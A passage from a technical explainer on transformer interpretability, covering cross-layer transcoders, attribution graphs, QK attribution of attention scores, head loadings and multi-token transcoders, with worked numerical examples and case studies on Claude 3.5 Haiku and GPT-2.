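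CLTs take a lot of compute to train. The team estimates that training one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B takes roughly 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and training one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844 hours. The team's own CLTs had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku.

### The local replacement model

If we swap a CLT for all the MLPs and run the model, small errors build up from layer to layer. For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model in three steps:

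1. They replace every MLP layer with the CLT's features.
2. They take the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on the prompt and treat them as constants.
3. They add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

The result reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt. This is partly by construction, since a bad CLT with large error terms would reproduce them just as well, so the match is not evidence that the model uses these features. To test that, the team changes features and observes the effects.

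The attribution graph of the prompt has nodes for token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is its virtual weight, meaning how much the target's pre-activation rises per unit of the source. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any bias.

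A program finds these weights with a backward pass. It starts with the target's encoder vector, at the target's layer and token, and carries it back through the original model. It applies a stop-gradient to every MLP output, attention pattern and normalisation denominator, which treats each as a constant, so the vector can travel back only along the residual stream and through the OV circuits. The virtual weight is the dot product of the vector that reaches the place where a source writes and that source's decoder vector. For a CLT feature, the program adds up the results for all the layers the feature writes to before the target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses ordinary transcoders, describes the same calculation, with one backward call finding all the edges into a target and the program repeating the call for each node.

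For example, given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. In the graph for this prompt, one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that raise the scores of sports in general. Another starts at Michael Jordan's name and leads to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some features also have edges straight to the output, so attention heads must carry their information there without another MLP feature in between.

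### An edge is a sum over paths

An edge can combine many paths through the attention layers. The backward pass calculates a Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the residual stream at the target changes with the residual stream at the source. Since only linear steps remain, Ameisen and colleagues can write the Jacobian as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through a head, which multiplies the vector by A^h(D,S) W_O^h W_V^h. A path's contribution is the product of its steps.

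Suppose a model has two tokens and two attention layers, each with one head, called P and Q. The source feature fires at token 1 before both heads, with an activation of 2, and the target feature is at token 2 after both. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in both heads. Token 2 attends to token 1 and to itself with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in head P, and 0.8 and 0.2 in head Q.

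Suppose that one unit of the source, sent through the OV circuit of P alone and read by the target's encoder, gives 0.6. Through Q alone it gives 1.0, and through P and then Q it gives 0.5. We leave out normalisation and any MLP features between the heads, which would be separate nodes. There are then four paths:

| First layer | Second layer | Contribution per unit |
|---|---|---|
| P moves it from token 1 to token 2 | Stays in the residual stream | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
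| Stays in the residual stream | Q moves it from token 1 to token 2 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 |
| P moves it from token 1 to token 2 | Q reads it at token 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| P reads it at token 1 | Q moves it from token 1 to token 2 | 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |

The virtual weight is 1.55, and the edge is 2 × 1.55 = 3.10. If the source were a CLT feature that also wrote to the MLP output between the two heads, the edge would include another path through Q.

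When the two features are at the same token, another path between them stays in the residual stream throughout. Apart from normalisation, its weight doesn't depend on the prompt, and Dunefsky and colleagues hoped this weight would describe a model's behaviour in general. Ameisen and colleagues found that such weights are hard to interpret by themselves. Millions of features share the residual stream, so the vectors of many pairs overlap by accident, even when the two features never fire together. For a feature that predicts the names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear connection to games.

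They had more success after multiplying each weight by how strongly the two features fire together:

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Here V_ij is the prompt-independent weight from feature i to feature j, and E is an average over a large set of text. With this correction, many more of the top connections made sense. But it reorders the list much more than removing accidental overlaps would, and it handles inhibition badly. A feature that reliably switches another off will hardly ever fire alongside it, so the formula gives that connection almost no weight.

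### Why long edges are hard to assign to heads

In the two-head example, P alone accounts for 0.30 of the virtual weight and Q alone for 0.80, but 0.45 comes from paths that use both. We need a further rule to divide that 0.45 between the heads. With more layers, even listing the paths becomes impractical. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer, since it can go through any of the heads or the residual stream. There are 371,293 combinations over five layers and about 138 billion over ten, before we count the tokens that each path could pass through.

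The total weight of the edge still takes little compute to calculate, because a backward pass sums the paths layer by layer without listing them. Only the breakdown by head becomes difficult. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that CLTs don't solve this problem, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The search that Dunefsky and colleagues use identifies the heads on each path, but only for the few paths it keeps.

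The remedy is to place features at every layer. If no edge crosses more than one attention layer, each edge is a simple sum over that layer's heads, and we can calculate each head's share, called its head loading. Kamath and colleagues tried three versions. The first keeps the transcoders and adds SAEs trained on each attention layer's output. The second also keeps the transcoders, but replaces the attention layers with a kind of transcoder that spans several tokens. The third drops the transcoders and trains SAEs on the residual stream at every layer.

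They chose the third because the first two accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the attributions. But an edge between residual-stream features may pass through an original MLP, so its weight again depends on the MLP's local derivative. Kamath and colleagues accept that such edges may be hard to interpret or apply only to one prompt. With the methods they tried, a researcher has to give up exact linearity through the MLPs, a breakdown by head, or a low error rate.

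### How much of the computation a graph covers

A strict test of a CLT is to replace all the MLPs with it and run the model without adding the errors back or freezing anything. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model. The most likely next token from the modified model matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. To leave out easy cases, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

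For individual graphs, the team uses two gentler measures. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix M holds these rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another over paths of any length is the corresponding entry of

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the input tokens.

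The second score is stricter because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, a two-step path preserves 64% of the influence and a four-step path preserves 41%. This helps explain why CLTs, which have shorter paths, score better. On one example prompt, a CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph made with ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. CLTs also scored better on average over a larger set of prompts.

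These scores describe the full graph, which is too large for anyone to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The team therefore keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output, and counts whatever it removes as error. For another example, a prompt that the model completes with an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
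|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

An error node has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one ends there. Usually this leaves a gap in an otherwise readable graph, but sometimes almost none of the graph is readable. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request with scrambled letters and capitalisation. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't tell what had activated the features behind the refusal. Such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data, which suggests graphs may be least complete on unusual prompts, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

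Graphs also leave out features that didn't fire, even when their silence is what matters. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Haiku that features for well-known people and facts suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to explain why the "can't answer" features are off, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. One can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but only after guessing which of tens of millions might be relevant. (The graphs also omit why heads attend where they do, and on some prompts that is the whole explanation.)

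### Open-source tools

Anyone can now make these graphs for smaller open models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe in detail in *circuit-tracer* (2025). The library computes the graph, displays it for labelling, and lets users change features to test the result. The first version supported two models with one or two billion parameters. By May 2026, the *circuit-tracer* package page listed models as large as Gemma-3 27B. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library called Attribute. Neuronpedia reports that independent versions have reproduced many of the original findings.

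Training the transcoders still takes the most compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as a drawback of these methods, along with their dependence on feature quality. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training CLTs and uses circuit-tracer to calculate the graphs. Memory is another limit. To run circuit-tracer on a two-billion-parameter model with a single GPU, *CodeCircuit* (2026) kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts over 550 characters, a limit that many ordinary chatbot requests exceed.

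*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take images as well as text, using ordinary transcoders and frozen attention patterns. Human experts still had to work out the final circuit from each graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of this work by having a language model group related features and label them. The labels are useful, but the procedure doesn't use each feature's layer and token, or the edges between features, so a person still has to work out how the groups are connected.

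Public tools have also begun to include attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for Qwen3-1.7B, in which attention has its own nodes.

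## What does a fixed attention pattern hide, and can it be recovered?

One test prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions visits to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". In the prompt's attribution graph, a strong edge runs from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" directly to the "Sally" logit. The edge correctly shows that attention heads carried the name from there, but the graph doesn't show why they copied that word rather than any other earlier word.

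The graph for a multiple-choice question is no more helpful. The question asks what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to the "B" in the list of options. If Haiku had wrongly answered "C", the graph would presumably have traced that to the "C" in the list.

On both prompts, the interesting computation is the choice of where to attend. Suppose a head gives the three option letters attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and raises each letter's score by 4 times its weight. The scores rise by 0.4, 3.2 and 0.4, so the model answers "B". A frozen-pattern attribution credits the 3.2 to the letter "B" in the prompt. The question and the dates get no credit, because they affect the answer only through the weights, which the attribution treats as constants.

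Kamath and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who developed these graphs, write that on many prompts the missing information "renders attribution graphs useless". To recover this information, they explain why a head attended where it did and identify which heads carried each edge.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which are linear functions of the residual stream at the destination and the source. The score is therefore bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector when we hold the other fixed. With W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K,

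score(D,S) = x_Dᵀ W_QK x_S / √d_head

Now use an SAE to rewrite both residual vectors as sums of features, a constant and an error term:

x_D = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε_D

x_S = Σ_j g_j d_j + b + ε_S

Here f_i and g_j are the feature activations at the destination and the source. (If the layer normalises its input first, Kamath and colleagues treat that step as linear and apply it to each feature direction.) Multiplying out gives

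√d_head × score(D,S) =

Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

\+ Σ_i f_i (d_iᵀ W_QK b) + Σ_j g_j (bᵀ W_QK d_j) + bᵀ W_QK b

\+ ε_Dᵀ W_QK x_S + (x_D − ε_D)ᵀ W_QK ε_S

The double sum has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The next three terms involve the constant b. When b on the query side interacts with a key-side feature, the head tends to attend to tokens with that feature whatever the current token is. The last two terms contain everything that involves an SAE error. All the terms add up to the recorded score, and listing them by size is called QK attribution.

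Ge and colleagues used this expansion earlier in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. One of their examples shows why the bias terms are worth keeping. In GPT-2 Small, head 1.1 attends to square brackets from any later token, and they attribute this mainly to a bias term interacting with the bracket features.

If the aunt's name in the first prompt is changed to "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ends after the second "Mary", Haiku completes it with "Sue". Suppose a head attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue", and two features are active at each of these tokens. In the products below, the activations are in brackets, and the last number is an invented weight per unit that already includes the division by √d_head.

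| Feature at the second "Mary" | Feature at "Sue": follows "Mary" (1.5) | Feature at "Sue": aunt's or uncle's name (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Aunt's or uncle's name (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

If the bias and error terms add another 0.2, the score is 4.0. Removing the "Mary" feature from the query lowers the score by its row total, 2.8. Removing the "follows 'Mary'" feature from the key lowers it by its column total, 2.4. But removing both lowers it by only 2.8, because the 2.4 comes from the pairing of these two features and is already included in the 2.8. Row totals and column totals are each meaningful, but adding a row total to a column total counts the pair they share twice.

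Kamath and colleagues found this kind of pattern on the real prompt. "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. Pairs that mix the two groups contribute little. The heads therefore have at least two independent reasons to attend to "Sue". The researchers call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. For example, a query-side bias also interacts with features for names in general, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names anyway.

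### Finding the heads that matter

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, so we need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues choose them by head loading, the share of a graph edge that each head carries. If the source feature has activation a_s and direction v_s, and the target feature has activation a_t and direction v_t, then head h contributes

a_s a_t × A^h(D,S) × (v_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h v_s)

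For example, suppose the activations are 2 and 3, and the product in the last brackets is 0.5 for each of two heads. If the heads give the source attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their contributions are 2.7 and 0.3. The first head contributes 90% of the attention part of the edge, so its QK circuit is the one to explain.

Both v_s and v_t are decoder directions. Graphs built from transcoders use the target's encoder vector instead, because a transcoder's encoder is part of the network that replaces the MLP. An SAE's encoder doesn't replace any part of the model, and Kamath and colleagues treat it only as a tool for measuring which features are active.

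Because the formula includes the recorded attention weight, a head that barely attends to the source has a loading near zero. Head loadings on a single prompt can therefore miss a head that matters because it did *not* attend to the source. Finding such a head requires comparing the prompt with another on which the head does attend.

### Induction and opposites

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from the "Sally" features to the features that raise the score of "Sally" at the end. The QK attributions for these heads suggest that they attend both to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles.

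Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means scaling a feature up or down while the model runs. They picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all the heads in the model, and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed only what these heads' QK circuits received, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. With the features removed, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. (They suspect that they had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending.)

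This test covers what the frozen graph left out, because it changes only where the heads attend. It doesn't explain how the information about "Aunt" reached the first "Sally". To find out, Kamath and colleagues looked at the edges between "Aunt" and "Sally". Most of these edges connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was 'Aunt'" feature, and one group of heads carries nearly all the strong ones. In these heads, a query-side feature for first names interacts with a key-side feature for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". So the heads act as previous-token heads, but they choose the token partly by its content.

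GPT-2 Small has a more literal version of the same mechanism. Ge and colleagues gave it a text in which "WebM" appears twice and examined head 5.1, which copies "M" to the second "Web". A query-side feature for "Web" interacts with a key-side feature for "the previous token was 'Web'". Kissane and colleagues found that this head needs at least two matching tokens. Two do match here, since "in" comes before "Web" both times, but the feature pairs that Ge and colleagues describe involve only "Web". A list of the largest pairs can thus be correct and still leave out a condition that the head depends on.

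Prompts that ask for an opposite show that the QK and OV circuits have different roles. Given *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for *The opposite of "small" is "*), Haiku answers "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and the Anthropic team guessed that certain heads reverse the meaning of what they copy. But this didn't explain why such heads would be active here and inactive in an ordinary sentence about something small.

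Based on the head loadings, a limited group of heads carries these edges. Their attention scores depend partly on features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the adjective features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

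*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a model with sparse attention. Features for opposition and for large quantities are among the strongest influences on one head's query, and the OV circuits of the heads involved turn a "large" representation into a "small" one.

### Multiple-choice questions

For the question about World War II, a fairly small group of heads carries the edges from "B". These heads attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active. Part of the attention score comes from a query-side bias, which suggests that the heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Another part comes from features that fire when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthen this tendency.

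To test their explanation of how the model picks a letter, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and added them to the tokens of option A or option C. The model's answer changed accordingly, which supports the explanation.

The account explains how the model finds the option that carries the "correct answer" feature, but not how that feature became active on 1945. The graph suggests that the model combines features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace this further because error nodes obscure what arrives from other tokens. QK attribution moves the unexplained step back to an earlier layer, and whether that step can be explained depends on the SAE.

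Luger and colleagues later examined one of these answer-selecting heads on ordinary text. They found that it helps the model repeat something from earlier in the text, such as the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Its OV circuit always copies what is stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit pairs a feature for "this is the relevant content" with a feature for "about to produce that content", but the particular features vary with the kind of text.

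The head can treat these features alike because its key weights map many "relevant content" features to similar directions, even though those features are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but they aren't fully convinced because they can't yet describe that function precisely enough to test it.

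### Heads that check whether a statement is correct

Haiku answers "Yes" when a prompt asks for a yes or no on whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

"Yes" traces back to a "plausible" feature, which represents plausible properties of things, and "No" traces back to a "discordant" feature, which represents statements that don't fit together. Both features receive strong input from the token "banana". The features at "banana" differ somewhat between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain why one prompt leads to the "plausible" feature and the other to the "discordant" feature.

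The explanation lies in the heads that carry the edges. On the yellow prompt, one set of heads (concordance heads) connects "banana" to the "plausible" feature. On the red prompt, a different set (discordance heads) connects it to the "discordant" feature. QK attributions show what switches the heads on:

| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
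|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises | Lowers |
| Red | Banana | Lowers | Raises |

The QK circuit therefore compares the colour with the fruit, which determines which heads attend to "banana". The OV circuits of those heads then write the corresponding verdict. A frozen-pattern graph includes the edges from "banana" on both prompts but omits the comparison that determines the verdict.

Kamath and colleagues intervened on the yellow prompt by weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of just one concordance or discordance head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and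 colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. At "23", a query-side feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with a key-side feature for the second number in the sum. When that number is 5, the interaction raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score. When it is 6, the interaction does the opposite. Here too, there was no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23. The evidence is weaker than for bananas because it consists of attributions and attention patterns.

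The eigenvalues of W_QK, which describe how the matrix stretches or reverses certain directions, provide evidence that doesn't depend on SAE features. They are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, a concordance head scores a source token higher when it resembles the destination token, and a discordance head does so when the two differ. This fits the proposed roles, although Kamath and colleagues say that more work is needed to establish which kinds of property the heads can check.

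### A query-key table for names

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used the same idea to examine how GPT-2 Small attends to the right name in the IOI task. They had found that layer 5 marks the repeated name with a feature that indicates whether the name first appeared before or after "and", and they wanted to know how this feature affects the name-mover heads.

On the path studied, S-inhibition head 8.6 carries layer 5's features from the second "John" to the end of the prompt, where they enter the query of name-mover head 9.9. The key-side features are those in the residual stream at the name after "and". Multiplying the features on each side by the weights along the path gives a table with one entry for each pair of query-side and key-side features.

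A few pairs of query and key features dominate the table. They include four query features, two for each order of the names, and two key features, which both seem to fire on names that follow "and".

| Prompt | Name after "and" | Feature that head 8.6 carries | Effect on attention to that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary … John" | Mary, the answer | Repeated name, earlier just before "and" | Raises it |
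| "Mary and John … John" | John, the repeated name | Repeated name, earlier just after "and" | Lowers it |

These eight pairs explain 62% of the variance in the path's scores over 100 prompts. Entries that involve an error term explain about 15%. Both figures are for a single path from one layer through one S-inhibition head, so they don't measure how much of head 9.9's full attention score the eight pairs explain.

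S-inhibition heads are so called because they reduce attention to the repeated name. The table corrects the earlier account of the circuit by showing that head 8.6 also increases attention to the answer when the answer comes after "and".

Ge and colleagues found a similar difference between the two orders with their own SAEs. In "John and Mary" prompts, the name movers attend to "Mary" through a feature for an entity that follows "and". In "Mary and John" prompts, the answer comes before "and", so the model instead relies on a feature that seems to mark the main subject of the text.

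### HeadVis

These case studies started from a prompt and looked for the heads involved. HeadVis, an interactive tool that Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, instead shows what a chosen head does across a large sample of text. A user can pick two tokens and see the feature pairs that account for the head's attention score, and the features that its OV circuit reads and writes. The public version includes a demonstration with all the heads of Gemma 3 1B.

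Its attributions explain the head in Haiku that links "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest feature pair combines a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. For ordinary induction, the largest pair would be "current token is X" with "token after X". Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match words across languages, first items of different lists, and "aunt" with "uncle".

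QK attribution can explain attention that looks senseless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pair that contributes most to the attention score combines an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature at "a", so the later head responds to information stored there that is unrelated to the word itself.

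Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to places that don't belong together. They tested this on 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, although one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The same relation appears in the head's queries and keys. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. A country's query has an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the query and key weights reverse the sign.

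The original text gave a less clear result. When "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", the head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the hypothesis predicts. But with 51 other African countries in the same position, the median attention was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated one part of what this head does with places.

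### A score is not an attention pattern

QK attribution explains the score a source token receives, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Suppose a head gives tokens of type A a score of 6, tokens of type B a score of 3, and all others a score of 0. With one B and one ordinary token in the text, B receives 95% of the attention. If we add an A, B's share falls to 5%, even though its score and every term in its attribution are unchanged.

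Luger and colleagues think heads may use this competition to implement rules such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". They don't know how common such rules are, because they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every source token, but they can't automatically find the important competitors.

The softmax does leave one quantity easy to explain. The ratio between two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

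ln [A(D,S₁) / A(D,S₂)] = score(D,S₁) − score(D,S₂)

Subtracting one token's attribution from the other's therefore explains exactly why the head preferred the first. Anything that contributes equally to both cancels. If the "Mary" feature in the earlier example also added 2.8 to a competing token's score, removing the feature would not change the balance between the two tokens, even though it has the largest row total in the table. If we ignore normalisation, the terms with the constant b on the key side always cancel in a model like GPT-2, because b is the same at every source.

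The same property explains an odd result from Liu and Deng, who used model weights to calculate scores between SAE features. The totals were negative in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B but strongly positive in the middle layers of two Gemma-2 models. Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the negative totals don't mean that Llama's heads attend less.

Even a large shift in attention may have little effect on what the head moves. Let u_S again be what source S would contribute to a downstream feature if it received all the attention, and let ū be the average of these values, weighted by the actual attention. If a feature pair adds a small amount c to the score of S, the downstream feature changes by about

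A(D,S) × (u_S − ū) × c

If u_S is close to ū, a feature pair can rank at the top of a QK attribution and still barely influence the output. Head loadings reduce this problem by showing which heads carry an important edge, but they don't measure how much the edge would change if the head attended elsewhere.

### The number of pairs

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 50 features are active at each token, a single score has 2,500 pairs. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 combinations of destination and source, so one head has about 12.6 million pairs, not counting the bias and error terms.

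Sorting the feature pairs by size helps only if a few of them dominate. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* describes heads by rules with one feature on each side. Its discussion points out that these rules can fail when one pair of features raises the score between two tokens and another lowers it, because the result depends on the balance between them. The features that determine where a head attends may also differ from those whose content it moves.

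Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the long list by deciding in advance what to look for. They collect queries together with keys that match them in one respect and keys that don't, then calculate

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where E is an average over many examples. If everything else about the keys is the same, ΔC isolates the interaction due to the match. A standard matrix decomposition then extracts the few directions in the queries and keys that produce it. This needs no SAE.

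In tests of the method on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, prompts placed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. An attention head can find the box by the object's identity or by its position in the order. The order component usually spanned two or three directions, and the identity component nine or ten. Swapping both components between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from the correct box to the other one, while swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

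Because the score is linear in the query, they could also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder, which is visible for every token. The method's main drawback is that it can only find features someone has thought to test. In experiments with small artificial models, it also stopped recovering features cleanly when the features needed more directions than the head had, because they then overlapped.

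### Position

GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, so SAE features can represent it. Ge and colleagues traced part of the attention in head 2.2, a previous-token head, to features that collect information from the position embeddings. In such a model, QK attribution can treat position like any other content.

Many newer models use rotary position encodings instead. They leave position out of the residual stream and rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on where the token is. When the head takes the dot product, only the distance τ between the two tokens matters, and the score becomes

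score(D,S) = x_Dᵀ W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K x_S / √d_head

where R_τ is the rotation for that distance. For any given pair of tokens, the score is still bilinear and the expansion still works. But the weight between two features is no longer a single number, because it changes with the distance between the tokens.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the query and key matrices of a language model into components and measures how strongly pairs of them interact at different distances between tokens. One pair in layer 1 interacts strongly when the tokens are close together and weakly or negatively when they are far apart, which helps the layer's heads attend to recent tokens. For other pairs, the interaction hardly changes with distance. A table of feature pairs calculated at one distance may therefore be wrong at another.

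Position may also matter on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. If the text had mentioned two aunts, we would expect the induction heads to favour the more recent one, and features for names and aunts can't make that distinction by themselves. Kamath and colleagues leave this question for future work.

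## What other ways are there to break attention into interpretable parts?

QK attribution explains why a head attended to a token, but it still uses the model's own heads as its units. If a model spreads one function over several heads, a single head's attention pattern shows only part of that function, and much of the pattern may belong to other functions. For this reason, some researchers replace the heads with a larger number of simpler parts. Others keep the heads and look for simpler structure in what determines their attention.

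### Attention superposition

Attention superposition applies the idea of superposition to attention heads. A layer may perform more functions than it has heads by spreading each function over several heads.

Two attention heads can together move a feature from only one token, even if neither head attends only to that token. Suppose the feature is active at two tokens, X and Y. Head 1 gives X a weight of 0.6 and Y a weight of 0.4. Head 2 gives Y a weight of 0.4 and puts the rest on the first token, where the feature is inactive. If both heads write the feature in the same direction but with opposite signs, the two contributions from Y cancel and the destination receives 0.6 from X.

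An SAE trained on the whole layer can still represent the result as one feature, and DFA will correctly attribute a total of zero to Y. Explaining why the heads attended where they did is harder. A QK attribution for head 1 would explain its attention to Y as well as X, even though its attention to Y has no effect on this feature.

### Multi-token transcoders

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts by Anthropic's interpretability team to find better units. They first trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an ordinary one. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't get the training to work well and turned to a simpler design, the multi-token transcoder.

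An ordinary transcoder reads and writes at the same token. In a multi-token transcoder, each feature has an encoder that reads the source token, a decoder that writes at the destination, and its own attention pattern to connect them. That pattern is a learned combination of the original heads' patterns:

P_i(D,S) = Σ_h c_i^h A^h(D,S)

The numbers c_i^h can be negative, so a feature can use the kind of cancellation described above. (The sum can also include a pattern in which every token attends only to itself, which lets the feature act like part of an MLP.) If the encoder gives feature i an activation of g_i(S) at each source, the decoder writes the feature at the destination with strength

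Σ_S P_i(D,S) g_i(S)

Jermyn and colleagues call the numbers c_i^h the feature's head loading vector. These numbers are the same on every prompt, unlike the head loadings of a graph edge. Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and loading vectors to match the layer's output while keeping few features active. A multi-token transcoder uses the original patterns A^h as recorded, so we can't use it to explain how they arose.

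The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had attention patterns that a person could describe. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and often several of them had nearly identical loading vectors. Other groups with similar loadings seemed to track position in a clause or predict punctuation.

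The size of these groups also gives evidence about how much information one attention function carries. An induction function might need to copy many kinds of content, while a function that recognises one word pair needs only one direction. Jermyn and colleagues therefore expected a few large groups and many small ones. They found a smooth range of sizes instead, which suggests there is no sharp division between the two kinds of function.

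They also asked whether it helps to learn jointly what content moves and how it moves. For comparison, they trained ordinary SAE features and then moved each one through a single head. These features were harder to interpret than those of a single-head multi-token transcoder, and reconstruction was comparable or worse except when very few features were active. They take this as evidence that the QK and OV circuits are matched to each other, so a dictionary trained on content alone divides that content in ways poorly suited to explaining attention.

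One drawback of this kind of transcoder is that it needs whole texts for training, because each feature connects different tokens, whereas an SAE can train on one token's activations at a time. Another is reconstruction error, which led Kamath and colleagues to drop these transcoders from their attribution graphs.

### Low-rank sparse attention

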